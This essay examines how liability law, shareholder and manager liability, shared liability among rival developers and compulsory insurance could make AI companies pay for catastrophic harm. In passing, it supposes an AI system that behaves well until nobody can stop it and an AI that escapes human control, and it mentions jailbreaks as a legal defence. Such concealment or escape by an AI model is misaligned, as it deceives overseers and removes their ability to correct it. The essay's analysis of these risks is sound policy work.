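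Governments often pay when companies can't, as Japan's did after Fukushima. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that a government can't credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster. Because it expects to bear some of the cost, it has a financial reason to make companies contribute in advance. He notes that this reason disappears for existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof too. Preventing extinction would not save a government money the way preventing a $100 billion disaster would.

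A disaster could also stop the courts from working even if most people survived. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shut down a country's electricity and banks for a year. The victims could name the company responsible, but the courts might have no staff or records. The company might also have lost much of its wealth. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, for example, are mostly promises of payment from banks, governments and other companies, and would be worth much less if the disaster had ruined those institutions.

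This case is less final than extinction, because courts can reopen and hear old claims. A company that expected this would still have some reason to be careful.

### People who would have been born

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, after yearly updates for prices and incomes. At that rate, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be valued at about $114 quadrillion, or roughly a thousand years of the world's current output. This total is only a rough reference point, because knowing what people would pay to reduce small risks is of little use for valuing the certain death of everyone.

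The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If 130 million people were born each year for another million years, they would number 130 trillion, about 16,000 times as many as are alive today. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from ever existing harms them, and about how much such a loss matters if it harms no one in particular. A court would never reach those questions, because people who never exist can't sue and have no relatives to sue for them.

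Courts could not compensate for this loss even if humanity survived. If a disaster killed nine people in ten and the rest rebuilt the legal system, survivors could claim for dead relatives and ruined property, but not for the descendants the dead would have had. Weil says the law should make developers feel the loss of "all future civilization", but ordinary damages cannot include it. A legislature could protect future people without waiting for them to sue, as it does when it regulates nuclear waste storage.

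### What courts award for a death

Courts don't count the full loss from the deaths of living people either. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) explains that under traditional English and American law, families couldn't recover damages for a wrongful death. American states began to change this by statute in the nineteenth century, but most of the damages they introduced are for what other people lose. In some states, dependants can claim the support the dead person would have given them, while in others the estate can claim the person's future income minus their expenses. Courts usually also allow damages for the family's distress and for any pain the person felt before dying.

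When someone is killed, most states allow no damages for the value of the lost years to the person who would have lived them, which lawyers call hedonic loss. Posner and Sunstein found only five states that did: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that only a living person could recover for "life's amenities", according to *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic Damages*.

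Taken literally, these rules mean that a company that instantly kills a retired person with no dependants might owe no more than the cost of the funeral. Juries often award more, but the amounts vary enormously. Posner and Sunstein's examples range from $10,000 for a 77-year-old killed in a collision with a train to $18.2 million after a car crash.

The value of a statistical life measures the dead person's own loss but not their dependants' losses, which are almost exactly what courts include in damages. Regulators also use the same figure for everyone, whatever their age or income.

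In a sample of American cases from 2001, the median award for a death was $961,000 and the mean was about $3.8 million. Around that time, federal agencies valued a life at an average of $5.4 million. For a disaster with many victims, the mean matters more than the median, because the total bill is the mean award multiplied by the number of deaths. On these figures, a company would pay about 70% of what regulators thought the lives were worth. By the formula in the earlier worked example, a strictly liable company would then take about 1.4 times the efficient risk, even if it could pay every award in full.

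Posner and Sunstein think the true gap is larger, because the agencies' figure leaves out dependants' losses. They estimate that average awards would at least double if courts counted the dead person's own loss as well as the family's.

In *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, Pressman (2021) says that leaving the dead person's loss out of damages may be reasonable if damages exist only to compensate, since nobody can compensate the dead. But if damages are also supposed to deter, Pressman argues, leaving out that loss makes deadly activities too cheap.

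Regulators can make the same mistake when they set fines. After General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, Viscusi argued in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) that companies' risk analyses and regulators' penalties had both priced lives too low. He proposed using the value of a statistical life for both.

### How much of the harm lies above a cap

Damages that undervalue deaths might double a company's risk. The limit on what anyone can pay could matter far more, depending on how much of the expected harm comes from disasters that exceed it. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters.

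A Pareto distribution gives a simple way to test this claim. Statisticians often use it for losses where a few huge events make up much of the total. It needs two numbers. The minimum, m, is the smallest accident included. The tail exponent, a, determines how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. The chance that an accident causes more than some amount of harm x is:

(m/x)^a

Accidents at least ten times as large are about 13 times rarer if a is 1.1, and about 32 times rarer if a is 1.5.

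Now let y be the most that anyone can pay for one accident. The average harm per accident is am/(a − 1). Adding up the chances of exceeding each amount from y upwards gives the average harm above y, which is m^a · y^(1−a)/(a − 1). Dividing this by the average harm gives the share of expected harm that nobody can pay for:

(m/y)^(a−1)/a

The formula works only if a is greater than 1. Otherwise the average harm is infinite.

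Weil says current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper used $1 trillion as the limit of what a company could insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the capacity of private insurers in the low tens of billions of dollars. The table shows the share of expected harm above three possible caps if the smallest accident costs $10 million.

| Most that anyone can pay (y) | a = 1.1 | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 |
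|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 46% | 21% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 36% | 13% | 0.7% |
| $1 trillion | 29% | 8% | 0.2% |

With an exponent of 1.1, only about one accident in 2,000 causes more than $10 billion in harm, but 46% of the expected harm lies beyond what a company with $10 billion could pay. Raising that cap to $1 trillion reduces the share only to 29%. With an exponent of 1.5, very little of the expected harm lies above the $10 billion cap.

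Nobody knows the exponent for harm from AI, or whether a Pareto distribution describes that harm, because there have been no AI catastrophes to estimate from. Weil's claim is about all the harm from disasters too large to compensate, including the part below the cap. In this model, those disasters cause more than half of the expected harm if the exponent a is below about 1.10 with a cap of $10 billion, or below about 1.06 with a cap of $1 trillion. His claim could well be true, but only if the distribution has a very heavy tail.

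The model also has no upper limit on harm. If harm is capped at the $114 quadrillion calculated earlier, the 46% falls to 40% and the 29% to 22%. More seriously, the model treats extinction as a larger version of an ordinary accident. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it might cause no small accidents, and the record of small accidents would then give no evidence of the danger.

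### Wouldn't the executives die too?

The people who run AI companies may seem to need no threat of a lawsuit to make them careful about a catastrophe that would kill them and their families.

Weil's answer on AXRP is that they would bear only a tiny part of the loss. He imagines a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $14.2 million per life, the expected loss to everyone alive is about $114 billion, more than twice the expected profit of $50 billion. (Large enough benefits to customers could reverse that result, unless the lives of future people count too.)

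The same bet looks excellent to an executive. By the regulators' figure, a one-in-a-million chance of dying counts as a loss of $14.20. Even if the executive cared about a hundred people and valued each of their lives at a thousand times the usual amount, the risk would count as a loss of $1.42 million. An executive who owned 1% of the company would expect to gain $500 million.

Self-preservation is a much better safeguard when the risk is large. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, pointed out that many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, though perhaps not from any one system. Few executives would take a 10% chance of killing their own children for money, but some don't believe the risk is that high. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was sceptical of existential risk. Liability alone has the same weakness, since a developer who thinks a disaster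 is impossible doesn't expect to pay for one. Weil would require insurance, so that the developer would also have to convince an insurer that the risk is low.

An executive may also believe the risk is high but take it because a rival will anyway. Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous systems, either of which could kill everyone. If one company holds back, its executives give up the profits and are still in danger from the other company's system. They may even think they are making the world safer by releasing first, if they trust their own engineers more than their rival's. A post on shared liability (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) names this kind of race as one of the main reasons AI companies spend too little on safety.

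### When a company that can pay doesn't have to

Victims can also fail to collect from a rich company after a disaster that leaves the courts untouched.

Victims may be unable to prove their case. To prove negligence, they must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that American courts wouldn't accept "don't build the system" as such a precaution. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still show that the company's AI caused the harm. That could be very hard if the attacker who started an epidemic had consulted several chatbots and a university library. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that AI systems are complex and poorly understood, and that many parties may have helped to create a dangerous one.

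The developer may also blame the user, arguing that the user's independent act broke the link between the developer's conduct and the injury. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to use this defence when somebody "jailbreaks" a model, or tricks it into ignoring its safety restrictions. It argues that courts should accept the defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers can't benefit from weak safeguards.

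Weil is more optimistic about tracing responsibility. He contrasts AI with climate change, where everyone's emissions contribute to every injury, and expects that victims of AI will often be able to identify a particular system and its developer. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that lawsuits over more diffuse harms, such as AI-generated misinformation or election interference, are unlikely to succeed.

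If victims could prove their case only one time in four, even the richest company would expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm. In the worked example, a strictly liable company would then run four times the efficient risk. A regulator avoids this problem because it can punish a company for skipping a safety test whether or not anyone was hurt, but it has to know in advance which tests are worth requiring.

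Lawsuits are also slow. BP's main settlement with the US government came five years after its oil spill, and the first court awards to Fukushima's victims became final after eleven years. AI developers often replace their models within months. Delay wouldn't weaken deterrence much if companies knew what they would eventually owe and courts added interest. But courts can't announce in advance how they will decide a new kind of case, so companies learn the rules mainly from early lawsuits. If AI improved suddenly, the first cases might still be in court when a far more dangerous system appeared. Legislatures could settle the liability rules beforehand, but they are slow too, which Oxford Law Blogs calls regulation's "pacing problem". An agency that already had the power to stop a release could act much faster than a court hearing a claim for damages.

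Weil also warns that strict rules may lead developers to move to countries with weaker ones, where their victims' courts can't easily reach them. He suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments. Developers can escape regulation just as easily by moving, and a regulator that bans the sale of a foreign model can't stop it from being dangerous in the country where its developer runs it.

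Governments are even harder to reach. Many are immune from lawsuits unless they consent, and Weil doubts that damages would influence officials much, because officials respond more to political pressure than to costs that taxpayers pay. Liability would therefore lose most of its effect if a government took over the leading AI companies. Regulation would also be less effective if lawmakers exempted the government's own projects.

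The law could also create a defendant with no assets to lose. Some scholars have discussed giving AI systems legal personhood, which would let people sue the system itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that the companies behind a system might then escape responsibility, leaving victims with judgments against an AI that owned nothing. Compulsory insurance or a rule that the developer remains liable could prevent this.

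A company might eventually become too powerful for a court to control. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one reader argued that a corporation able to kill millions of people would be a geopolitical power and might care less about national laws. Another reader worried that an offender could take control of the future before a court had finished the case. An AI system that had escaped human control would be even harder to deal with, since neither a judgment against its developer nor a regulator's fine would stop it. To prevent such an escape, a government would have to act earlier, either by restricting what companies may build or by charging them for the risk while it could still collect the money.

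## Could owners, managers or rival companies be made to pay?

When a company can't pay a judgment in full, the law could make its shareholders, managers or competitors pay the rest. They may have money that the company lacks, and they would have a reason to care about its safety if they expected to pay for its accidents.

### Making shareholders pay

The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that each shareholder should owe unpaid damages in proportion to their shares. Lawyers call this pro rata liability. If the firm in the earlier example, which has $10 billion, caused $100 billion of harm, $90 billion would be unpaid. An investor with 1% of the shares would owe $900 million, and their shares would be worthless.

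Under the alternative, joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole shortfall from any shareholder who has the money. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5% and two hoteliers with few assets own the rest. If a fire leaves $200 million of damages unpaid, the investor owes $10 million under the pro rata rule but could owe the full $200 million under the joint rule. The joint rule gets victims more money when some owners are poor, but it makes even a small shareholding risky for a wealthy investor.

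Easterbrook and Fischel's *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), the best-known economic defence of limited liability, is largely about this danger. Investors who could lose everything through one bad company would buy shares in only a few companies and watch them closely, which is expensive. They would also have to watch the other shareholders, because they might have to pay more if the others were poor. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so it would have no single market price that reflected what investors knew about the company. Takeovers, which help remove bad managers, would be harder because the buyers are usually rich. Managers might also reject worthwhile but risky projects to protect their shareholders from ruin.

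Easterbrook and Fischel add that lenders often ask the owners of small companies for personal guarantees but seldom ask the owners of large ones, which suggests that limited liability suits both sides. This is good evidence about lenders, but it doesn't apply to accident victims, who never negotiate with the company. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that limited liability harms these victims. They expect insurance to reduce the harm, since managers want the firm to survive a lawsuit, but they concede that insurers exclude very large losses.

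Hansmann and Kraakman reply that most of these problems come from the joint rule. Under the pro rata rule, what a shareholder owes depends only on their own holding, so nobody needs to know how rich the other shareholders are, and spreading money across many companies still reduces risk. They would also keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers. They accept that large stakes in risky companies would become less attractive, which would leave fewer big shareholders to monitor managers.

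Another objection to making shareholders pay is that those of a large company have too little control over its managers. Hansmann and Kraakman reply with the example of a company that has $2 billion and causes $3 billion of harm. If the company is liable, its shareholders lose the first $2 billion through the fall in the value of their shares. If their lack of control excuses them from paying the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from losing the first $2 billion, and the company shouldn't be liable at all, which few people would accept.

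### How much shareholders could pay

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a public company's value by more than about five times. At that multiple, an investor with $5,000 of the company's shares in a $100,000 portfolio would owe $25,000, which would be painful but not ruinous.

A $10 trillion disaster would come close to that limit even for one of the world's most valuable companies. If Anthropic paid out its $237 billion, its shareholders would owe about $9.8 trillion, or 4.9 times its market value of $2 trillion. Most investors with a small part of their savings in Anthropic could pay their share if the rest kept its value, but a disaster of that size might bring down the price of almost everything else they owned. Founders and employees, who may have most of their wealth in the company, could pay very little of what they owed, and under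 the pro rata rule nobody else would have to cover the shortfall.

The rule could make a company safer even if courts collected only part of the money. Suppose the firm with $10 billion is strictly liable. If its managers expected shareholders to pay half of the $90 billion, and if they treated that loss as the firm's own, the firm would act as if it had $55 billion. It would spend $40.1 million a year on care instead of $23.0 million, and its yearly risk of an accident would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,500.

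### Collecting the money

A court would need to decide which shareholders owe the money, because shares change hands every day. If it chose the people who held shares on the day of the judgment, investors would sell their shares beforehand, or even give them away, to people who couldn't pay. If it chose those who held shares when the harm happened, it would struggle with harms such as asbestos disease, which develop over decades. Hansmann and Kraakman would use the earliest of three dates: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that such claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. Anyone who bought shares later would owe nothing for that harm, so trading could continue.

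Hansmann and Kraakman think courts could collect from thousands of shareholders at a reasonable cost. Bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of customers, and most shareholders could dispute little except whether they owned shares on the date used to decide who is liable. Lynn LoPucki, who predicted the death of liability in the 1990s, objects in *Against Limited Liability* that holding shareholders liable would require thousands of lawsuits.

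Another question is which courts could order a distant shareholder to pay. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that limits on the reach of state courts and state law would prevent a single American state from adopting the rule, though she thought Congress could. Hansmann and Kraakman respond to her in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*.

Shares might also move to owners who have little to lose, whom Hansmann and Kraakman call "high rollers". They cite a Texas oil trader who, in 1990, was offering to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so be liable for any spill, for at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American assets and move his family to Switzerland to keep his money away from American courts.

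Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many industries could find enough high rollers, who must be rich enough to buy a chemical plant, too poor to pay for an explosion, able to run the business and willing to risk nearly everything. Specialised equipment is also poor security for a loan, so the buyer would need a lot of their own money. That requirement is less reassuring for AI, because developers rent much of their computing. Shares could also move to foreign investors whom the victims' courts couldn't reach.

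Investors could avoid the rule by lending money instead of buying shares. A convertible note, for example, lets an investor start as a lender and take shares later if the company does well. Hansmann and Kraakman would allow courts to treat a loan as shares if its obvious purpose was to avoid liability.

Their proposal carries a risk for victims too. A company would normally pay all its lenders and suppliers before its accident victims, because the victims could collect any shortfall from shareholders. If that collection failed, victims could end up with less than they get now. At Anthropic, suppliers' claims under computing contracts might leave nothing in the company for victims.

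### What happened when owners were liable

Unlimited shareholder liability was once common, and most places did not abandon it for torts until after about 1850. Large companies emerged under it, so it is at least compatible with economic development. But when Hansmann and Kraakman reviewed the history in 1991, they found that nobody had gathered enough evidence to say whether unlimited liability made firms more careful or how hard it was to enforce.

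They don't think its disappearance proves that it would fail today. Lawmakers were mainly thinking about business debts and seem to have applied the same rule to accidents without much consideration. Corporate subsidiaries were rare then, insurance was poorly developed, and few accidents could bankrupt a public company.

More recent evidence comes from the American hazardous waste industry, which in the 1970s consisted mostly of small firms with little capital. A 1976 law required them to hold minimum assets or insurance and pushed them towards more expensive equipment. The Superfund law of 1980 then allowed courts to hold some parent companies, lenders and customers liable for cleanup costs. By 1991, the industry had fewer firms, and they were larger and better funded. Supporters of wider liability would hope for this result, but the new equipment alone might have driven out small firms,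 and better-funded firms are not necessarily safer.

### When courts already reach the owners

Courts can already make owners pay by piercing the corporate veil, and *Bestfoods* left this route open against parent companies. Courts rarely do this, and they use vague legal tests, such as whether the company was a "mere instrumentality" of its owner. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that the decisions make more sense than the tests, because courts tend to pierce the veil where limited liability does the least good and creates the most danger.

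The cases they describe mostly involve companies with a few owners who also run the business, or subsidiaries. These owners don't need limited liability to spread their savings across many investments or to trade shares easily. Courts also consider whether the owners put in far less money than is normal for that kind of business, and whether they misled creditors about who would pay the company's debts.

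Veil piercing poses almost no risk to ordinary shareholders in a public company. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a survey of cases by the law professor Robert Thompson, who found that courts had never pierced the veil of a public company. People harmed by an AI subsidiary might be able to make its parent company pay, but *Walkovszky* shows that proving the subsidiary had too little insurance may not be enough.

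Some scholars want courts to pierce the veil more often. Millon proposes in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* that owners lose their protection if their company does something likely to injure people but doesn't have a reasonable amount of insurance or cash. This rule would fit the taxi case well, but a reasonable amount is hard to define for an AI developer. If insurers sell no more than $20 billion of cover, a court might call that amount reasonable even though the developer could cause $10 trillion of harm.

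Hansmann and Kraakman oppose extending liability to only some owners because companies would restructure to avoid it. If parents were liable only for subsidiaries they owned completely, a parent could escape liability by selling 5% of the shares. Easterbrook and Fischel worry that routinely piercing the corporate veil of large taxi companies would favour owners with only one cab, who are less likely to be well insured.

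LoPucki would base liability on control instead of share ownership, so whoever actually controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act would have to pay. Victims could usually bring a single lawsuit.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, contains a similar idea. It would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for disasters such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It would extend this liability to anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over how it builds, tests or releases models. It would exempt passive investors, lenders and board members who have no such authority.

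A parent company that ran its subsidiary's AI training would therefore have to pay, while a pension fund that merely held shares would not. Such a rule is much easier to enforce than a claim against millions of shareholders, but it leaves most of the shareholders' money out of reach. It could also encourage parent companies to stay out of their subsidiaries' safety decisions to avoid counting as in control.

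### Making managers pay

Managers could pay for only a tiny part of a catastrophe. A chief executive with $1 billion could cover 0.01% of a $10 trillion disaster. The main reason to make managers liable is to influence their decisions.

If damages would already bankrupt a company, an additional fine takes nothing more from its shareholders and may leave less for victims. But its managers could still lose their savings, careers and freedom. Easterbrook and Fischel explain that managers who could be held liable for damages the company can't pay have a reason to make sure it holds enough capital and insurance. Companies often promise to cover their managers' legal bills and damages, but a company that has run out of money can't keep that promise, so managers still have a reason to make sure it has enough.

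Personal liability stops working well once the harm is far larger than any manager's fortune. Hansmann and Kraakman expect that some uninsured managers would spend too much on safety and many more would resign. The company could then pay a high salary to someone willing to take the risk. Suppose a manager has $50 million and the company has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year. The manager's expected loss is $50,000 a year, so an extra $1 million in salary might easily make the job attractive.

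Another option is to claw back pay, which means taking back bonuses if serious harm or misconduct comes to light later. This is useful where harm takes years to appear, because managers may otherwise collect their bonuses and leave. It is easier to enforce if the company holds back the bonus for several years, so the manager can't spend it first. But a clawback can take no more than the company paid, so a manager who took risks with safety would at worst lose the bonus.

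*Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests* argues that limiting bankers' rewards is not enough and that bankers should personally owe some money if their firms fail. It suggests requiring them to sign a partnership agreement or to hold assessable stock, whose owners can be required to put in more money. An AI company's executives could take on the same obligation, though their savings would limit how much they could pay.

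Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but a small chance of prison may not deter them much. If an executive would go to prison for 20 years after a disaster that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the expected sentence for taking that risk is about a week. By contrast, if hiding a dangerous test result carries a two-year sentence, and investigators catch half of the people who do it, the expected sentence is a year.

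Criminal penalties are therefore likely to deter more when they punish specific misconduct that investigators can detect before a disaster, but the law must first define that misconduct. If prosecutors must prove that an executive knew about a danger, executives may prefer not to ask for tests that could reveal one. Hansmann and Kraakman think that criminal penalties may be necessary for serious offences that are hard to detect, but that punishing individuals is too costly to replace company liability.

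Executives might also fear that an angry legislature would try to take everything they own after a catastrophe, whatever the law had said beforehand. That fear might restrain some of them even if no legislature ever passed such a law. In the United States, however, the Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing particular people without a trial, so executives have good reason to doubt the threat.

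### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when one frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. It resembles the guaranty funds that American states use for insurance companies, in which surviving insurers help pay an insolvent insurer's customers. The American nuclear industry also has an arrangement for pooling payments.

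Each rival would pay in proportion to its riskiness. Suppose a developer leaves $90 billion unpaid, and a regulator gives its three rivals riskiness scores of 50, 30 and 20. They would owe $45 billion, $27 billion and $18 billion. Friedman suggests calculating riskiness from figures such as the computing power a developer uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, similarly uses formulas to decide how much each bank contributes.

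A safer developer should therefore pay less, but the figures Friedman lists mostly measure size. A company that doubled its spending on safety and kept the same models and customers would owe as much as before. Friedman warns that regulations based on a fixed number of parameters can become outdated when smaller models gain dangerous abilities, and a formula that counted parameters could go wrong for the same reason. Including independent safety audits in the formula would help if the auditors could measure safety reliably.

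### Would rivals make each other safer?

Under Friedman's simplest trigger, rivals pay only after the responsible company has used up all its own money. This avoids adding to moral hazard, because the company still loses everything it has. But it also gives the company no new reason of its own to be careful, so the firm with $10 billion would spend no more on care than before. Any improvement would have to come from its rivals.

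Its rivals would have a good reason to pay for the firm to take more care. At a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, they would together pay an average of $90 million a year. If they persuaded the firm to take efficient care, that would fall to $9 million. The extra care costs $23 million a year, so the rivals could pay for all of it and still save $58 million. The rival responsible for half of the shared bill would gain even if it paid for the extra care alone.

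Friedman expects shared liability to lead developers to agree on safety standards, hire outside auditors and share tools that make AI systems safer. A developer normally has little reason to pay for such tools, because competitors can copy them and they are hard to make money from. Under shared liability, a developer would benefit when a competitor used them. Developers might also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do, and offer more cover to those that met higher standards.

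This depends on rivals being able to see and influence what a secretive competitor does. A developer might refuse to reveal its training methods, or sign an agreement and then ignore it. Rivals can't order it to delay a release unless a contract or the law gives them that power. Each rival may also leave the checking to the others. These problems should be easier to solve with five developers than with fifty, but the insurance guaranty funds aren't evidence that rivals can solve them, because state regulators supervise insurers directly.

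Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company runs out of money. He worries that letting that company fail could interrupt valuable safety research or allow a less scrupulous company to acquire its staff and technology. The law could set the threshold at which rivals start paying as a fixed sum or a percentage of what the responsible company can pay, or let an agency decide.

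Making rivals pay before the company's own money ran out would weaken its reason to be careful. If rivals paid everything above $5 billion, the firm with $10 billion would run twice the risk of an accident, just as it would if its shareholders expected a rescue to save half their money. To prevent this, Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans the company must repay, and denying it government grants and legal protections. He also argues that rivals would press the company harder if they saw it becoming reckless, but that pressure would help only if the company had to act on it.

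Regular cooperation between competitors may also break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that reduce competition. An agreement to delay dangerous models could protect developers' profits as well as the public. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under the "rule of reason", by which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he would add an explicit exemption to the law to remove any doubt. Companies could abuse a broad exemption, for example by setting standards that keep out new competitors without making anyone safer.

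### How far the shared money would go

In a reply below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimated that joint and several liability would raise the largest harm defendants could pay for by less than a factor of ten. He was responding to a reader's suggestion that the company, its programmers and the system's operator share liability, not to Friedman's proposal, but his estimate seems about right for the largest developers. If five of them could each pay $237 billion, together they could pay about $1.2 trillion, or 12% of a $10 trillion disaster.

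If the rivals could make the responsible company act as though the whole pool were its own money, the company would take about eight times the efficient risk instead of 42 times. That is the best case. A disaster caused by one AI model could drive customers and investors away from the others, so the pool might shrink when victims needed it.

The pool would make a much bigger difference if a small developer caused the disaster. It would give victims of a company with $1 billion more than a thousand times as much money to claim. Careful, wealthy developers would also subsidise careless ones most in such cases, and may reasonably complain that they had no part in building the dangerous model and no power to stop its release.

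The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids part of this unfairness by making only the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly liable. If one company released a model and another retrained it before it caused a disaster, victims could collect full damages from either company. The one that paid could then seek a share from the other, based on how much each had contributed to the harm. But a developer would have no financial reason to monitor a rival whose models it had not helped build, and victims could not collect from companies that had not contributed to the harmful model.

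## Can insurance supply the missing money and the missing caution?

A company pays for insurance in small yearly premiums before any disaster, while it can still afford to, whereas shareholders, managers and rivals would have to pay afterwards, when they might have lost much of their own money. If the law required AI developers to insure against the harm they might cause, victims would have more money to claim. If insurers also charged safer companies less, developers would have a reason to be careful every year.

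### Turning a rare loss into a yearly bill

Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that has $200 million and runs a nuclear plant where a serious accident could cause about $1 billion of harm. The utility could never pay $1 billion, but it could pay for a policy that covers that amount. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 each year and insurers charge the expected loss, so the policy costs $1 million a year. Without insurance, the utility's expected payments are only $200,000 a year, so it probably won't buy the policy unless the law requires it to.

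Compulsory cover makes the utility count the full expected harm when it decides what to build. It will choose a nuclear plant over a coal-fired one only if the savings in production costs exceed the increase in its premium.

Shavell shows that a firm that must insure against the full harm it could cause takes efficient care if insurers can observe its precautions and adjust the premium to match. If they can't, the firm takes no care, because the insurer pays for every accident and the premium stays the same whatever the firm does.

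Suppose better training for the plant's operators would halve the risk of an accident. That would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, so both training programmes in the table are worth having.

| The utility's position | Its yearly saving from halving the risk | Training that costs $80,000 a year | Training that costs $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | Buys it | Doesn't buy it |
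| Full insurance, and the premium reflects training | $500,000 | Buys it | Buys it |
| Full insurance, and the premium ignores training | Nothing | Doesn't buy it | Doesn't buy it |

If an insurer can't see how well a plant's operators are trained, insuring the plant makes it more dangerous than it would be with no insurance. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of this danger.

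A firm with only partial cover still has something to lose. The firm in the earlier worked example has $10 billion and could cause $100 billion of harm. If the law makes it buy $20 billion of cover and the insurer can observe its care, the firm behaves as if it had $30 billion. It spends $34.0 million a year on care instead of $23.0 million, and its yearly risk of an accident falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. If the insurer can't observe its care, the firm still spends about $23.0 million, because a disaster would take its $10 billion with or without the cover.

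The premium itself can make such a firm slightly less careful. Shavell describes someone with $200,000 who could cause $1 million of harm and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover. A serious accident would now cost them only the remaining $170,000, so they have less reason to avoid one.

Compulsory insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer charges only for damages it expects to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a Californian policy report, makes this point against the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. Premiums would therefore leave out any harm that victims couldn't prove in court.

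### Requiring assets instead

A government could instead allow only companies with a minimum amount of assets to do something dangerous. This keeps out the companies with the least to lose, and it doesn't make the others less careful.

But it also keeps out firms that could have paid for the risk they create. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. If the law requires $2 million in assets, a firm with less can't operate, even if it would willingly pay $100,000 for the risk. Under an insurance requirement, it would need only enough money for the premium.

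In his 2005 comparison, Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care companies take. If they can't, either may be better. Insurance is better where precautions make little difference to the risk, because it then mainly discourages activities that aren't worth the harm. Where precautions matter a great deal and the activity is worthwhile anyway, an asset requirement is better.

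Shavell also argues that both kinds of requirement tend to be undesirable when the people at risk are the firm's own customers. Customers who know about the danger will pay less for the product or refuse to buy it, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer. People who live near a chemical plant have no such influence over it.

Most of the laws Shavell examined let firms combine insurance and assets to reach the required amount. Under such a law, Alphabet could meet a $20 billion requirement with its assets alone, while a start-up such as Mistral would have to find an insurer willing to cover it.

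### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if insurers' efforts to prevent accidents reduce harm by more than their clients' carelessness increases it. Legal scholars disagree about how often this happens.

According to Trout, the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that an insurer does much of a regulator's work, since it has to estimate harm, monitor behaviour and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Supporters of this view point to insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their clients or paid for safety research. Trout adds that insurers lobbied the American government to make airbags compulsory.

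Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases of insurers doing much less. According to Trout, critics have found insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, and others that encouraged clients to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. Competition explains part of the problem. If an insurer pays to make a factory safer, a competitor can offer the factory a lower premium and benefit from the improvement. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective.

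These cases show that insurers can succeed or fail, but not how often they do either. Better evidence comes from Michigan, where fuel tank leaks fell by more than 20% after private insurers replaced a state fund. But insurers can learn about fuel tanks from thousands of past leaks.

Trout thinks research on pollution insurance shows that coverage can make firms less careful about small, frequent spills but more careful about catastrophic ones. However, the spills he counts as catastrophic include leaks from tanks like Michigan's, and Hurricane Katrina did about a million times as much damage as one such leak.

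Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures, is a closer comparison with AI because the technology changes quickly. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use its record to argue that making developers pay for all the harm they cause may not be the best way to make AI safer. As Trout explains their argument, insurers would struggle to judge how risky a particular AI developer was, so they would base premiums mainly on easily checked traits such as size and industry. A developer would therefore save little on premiums by becoming safer.

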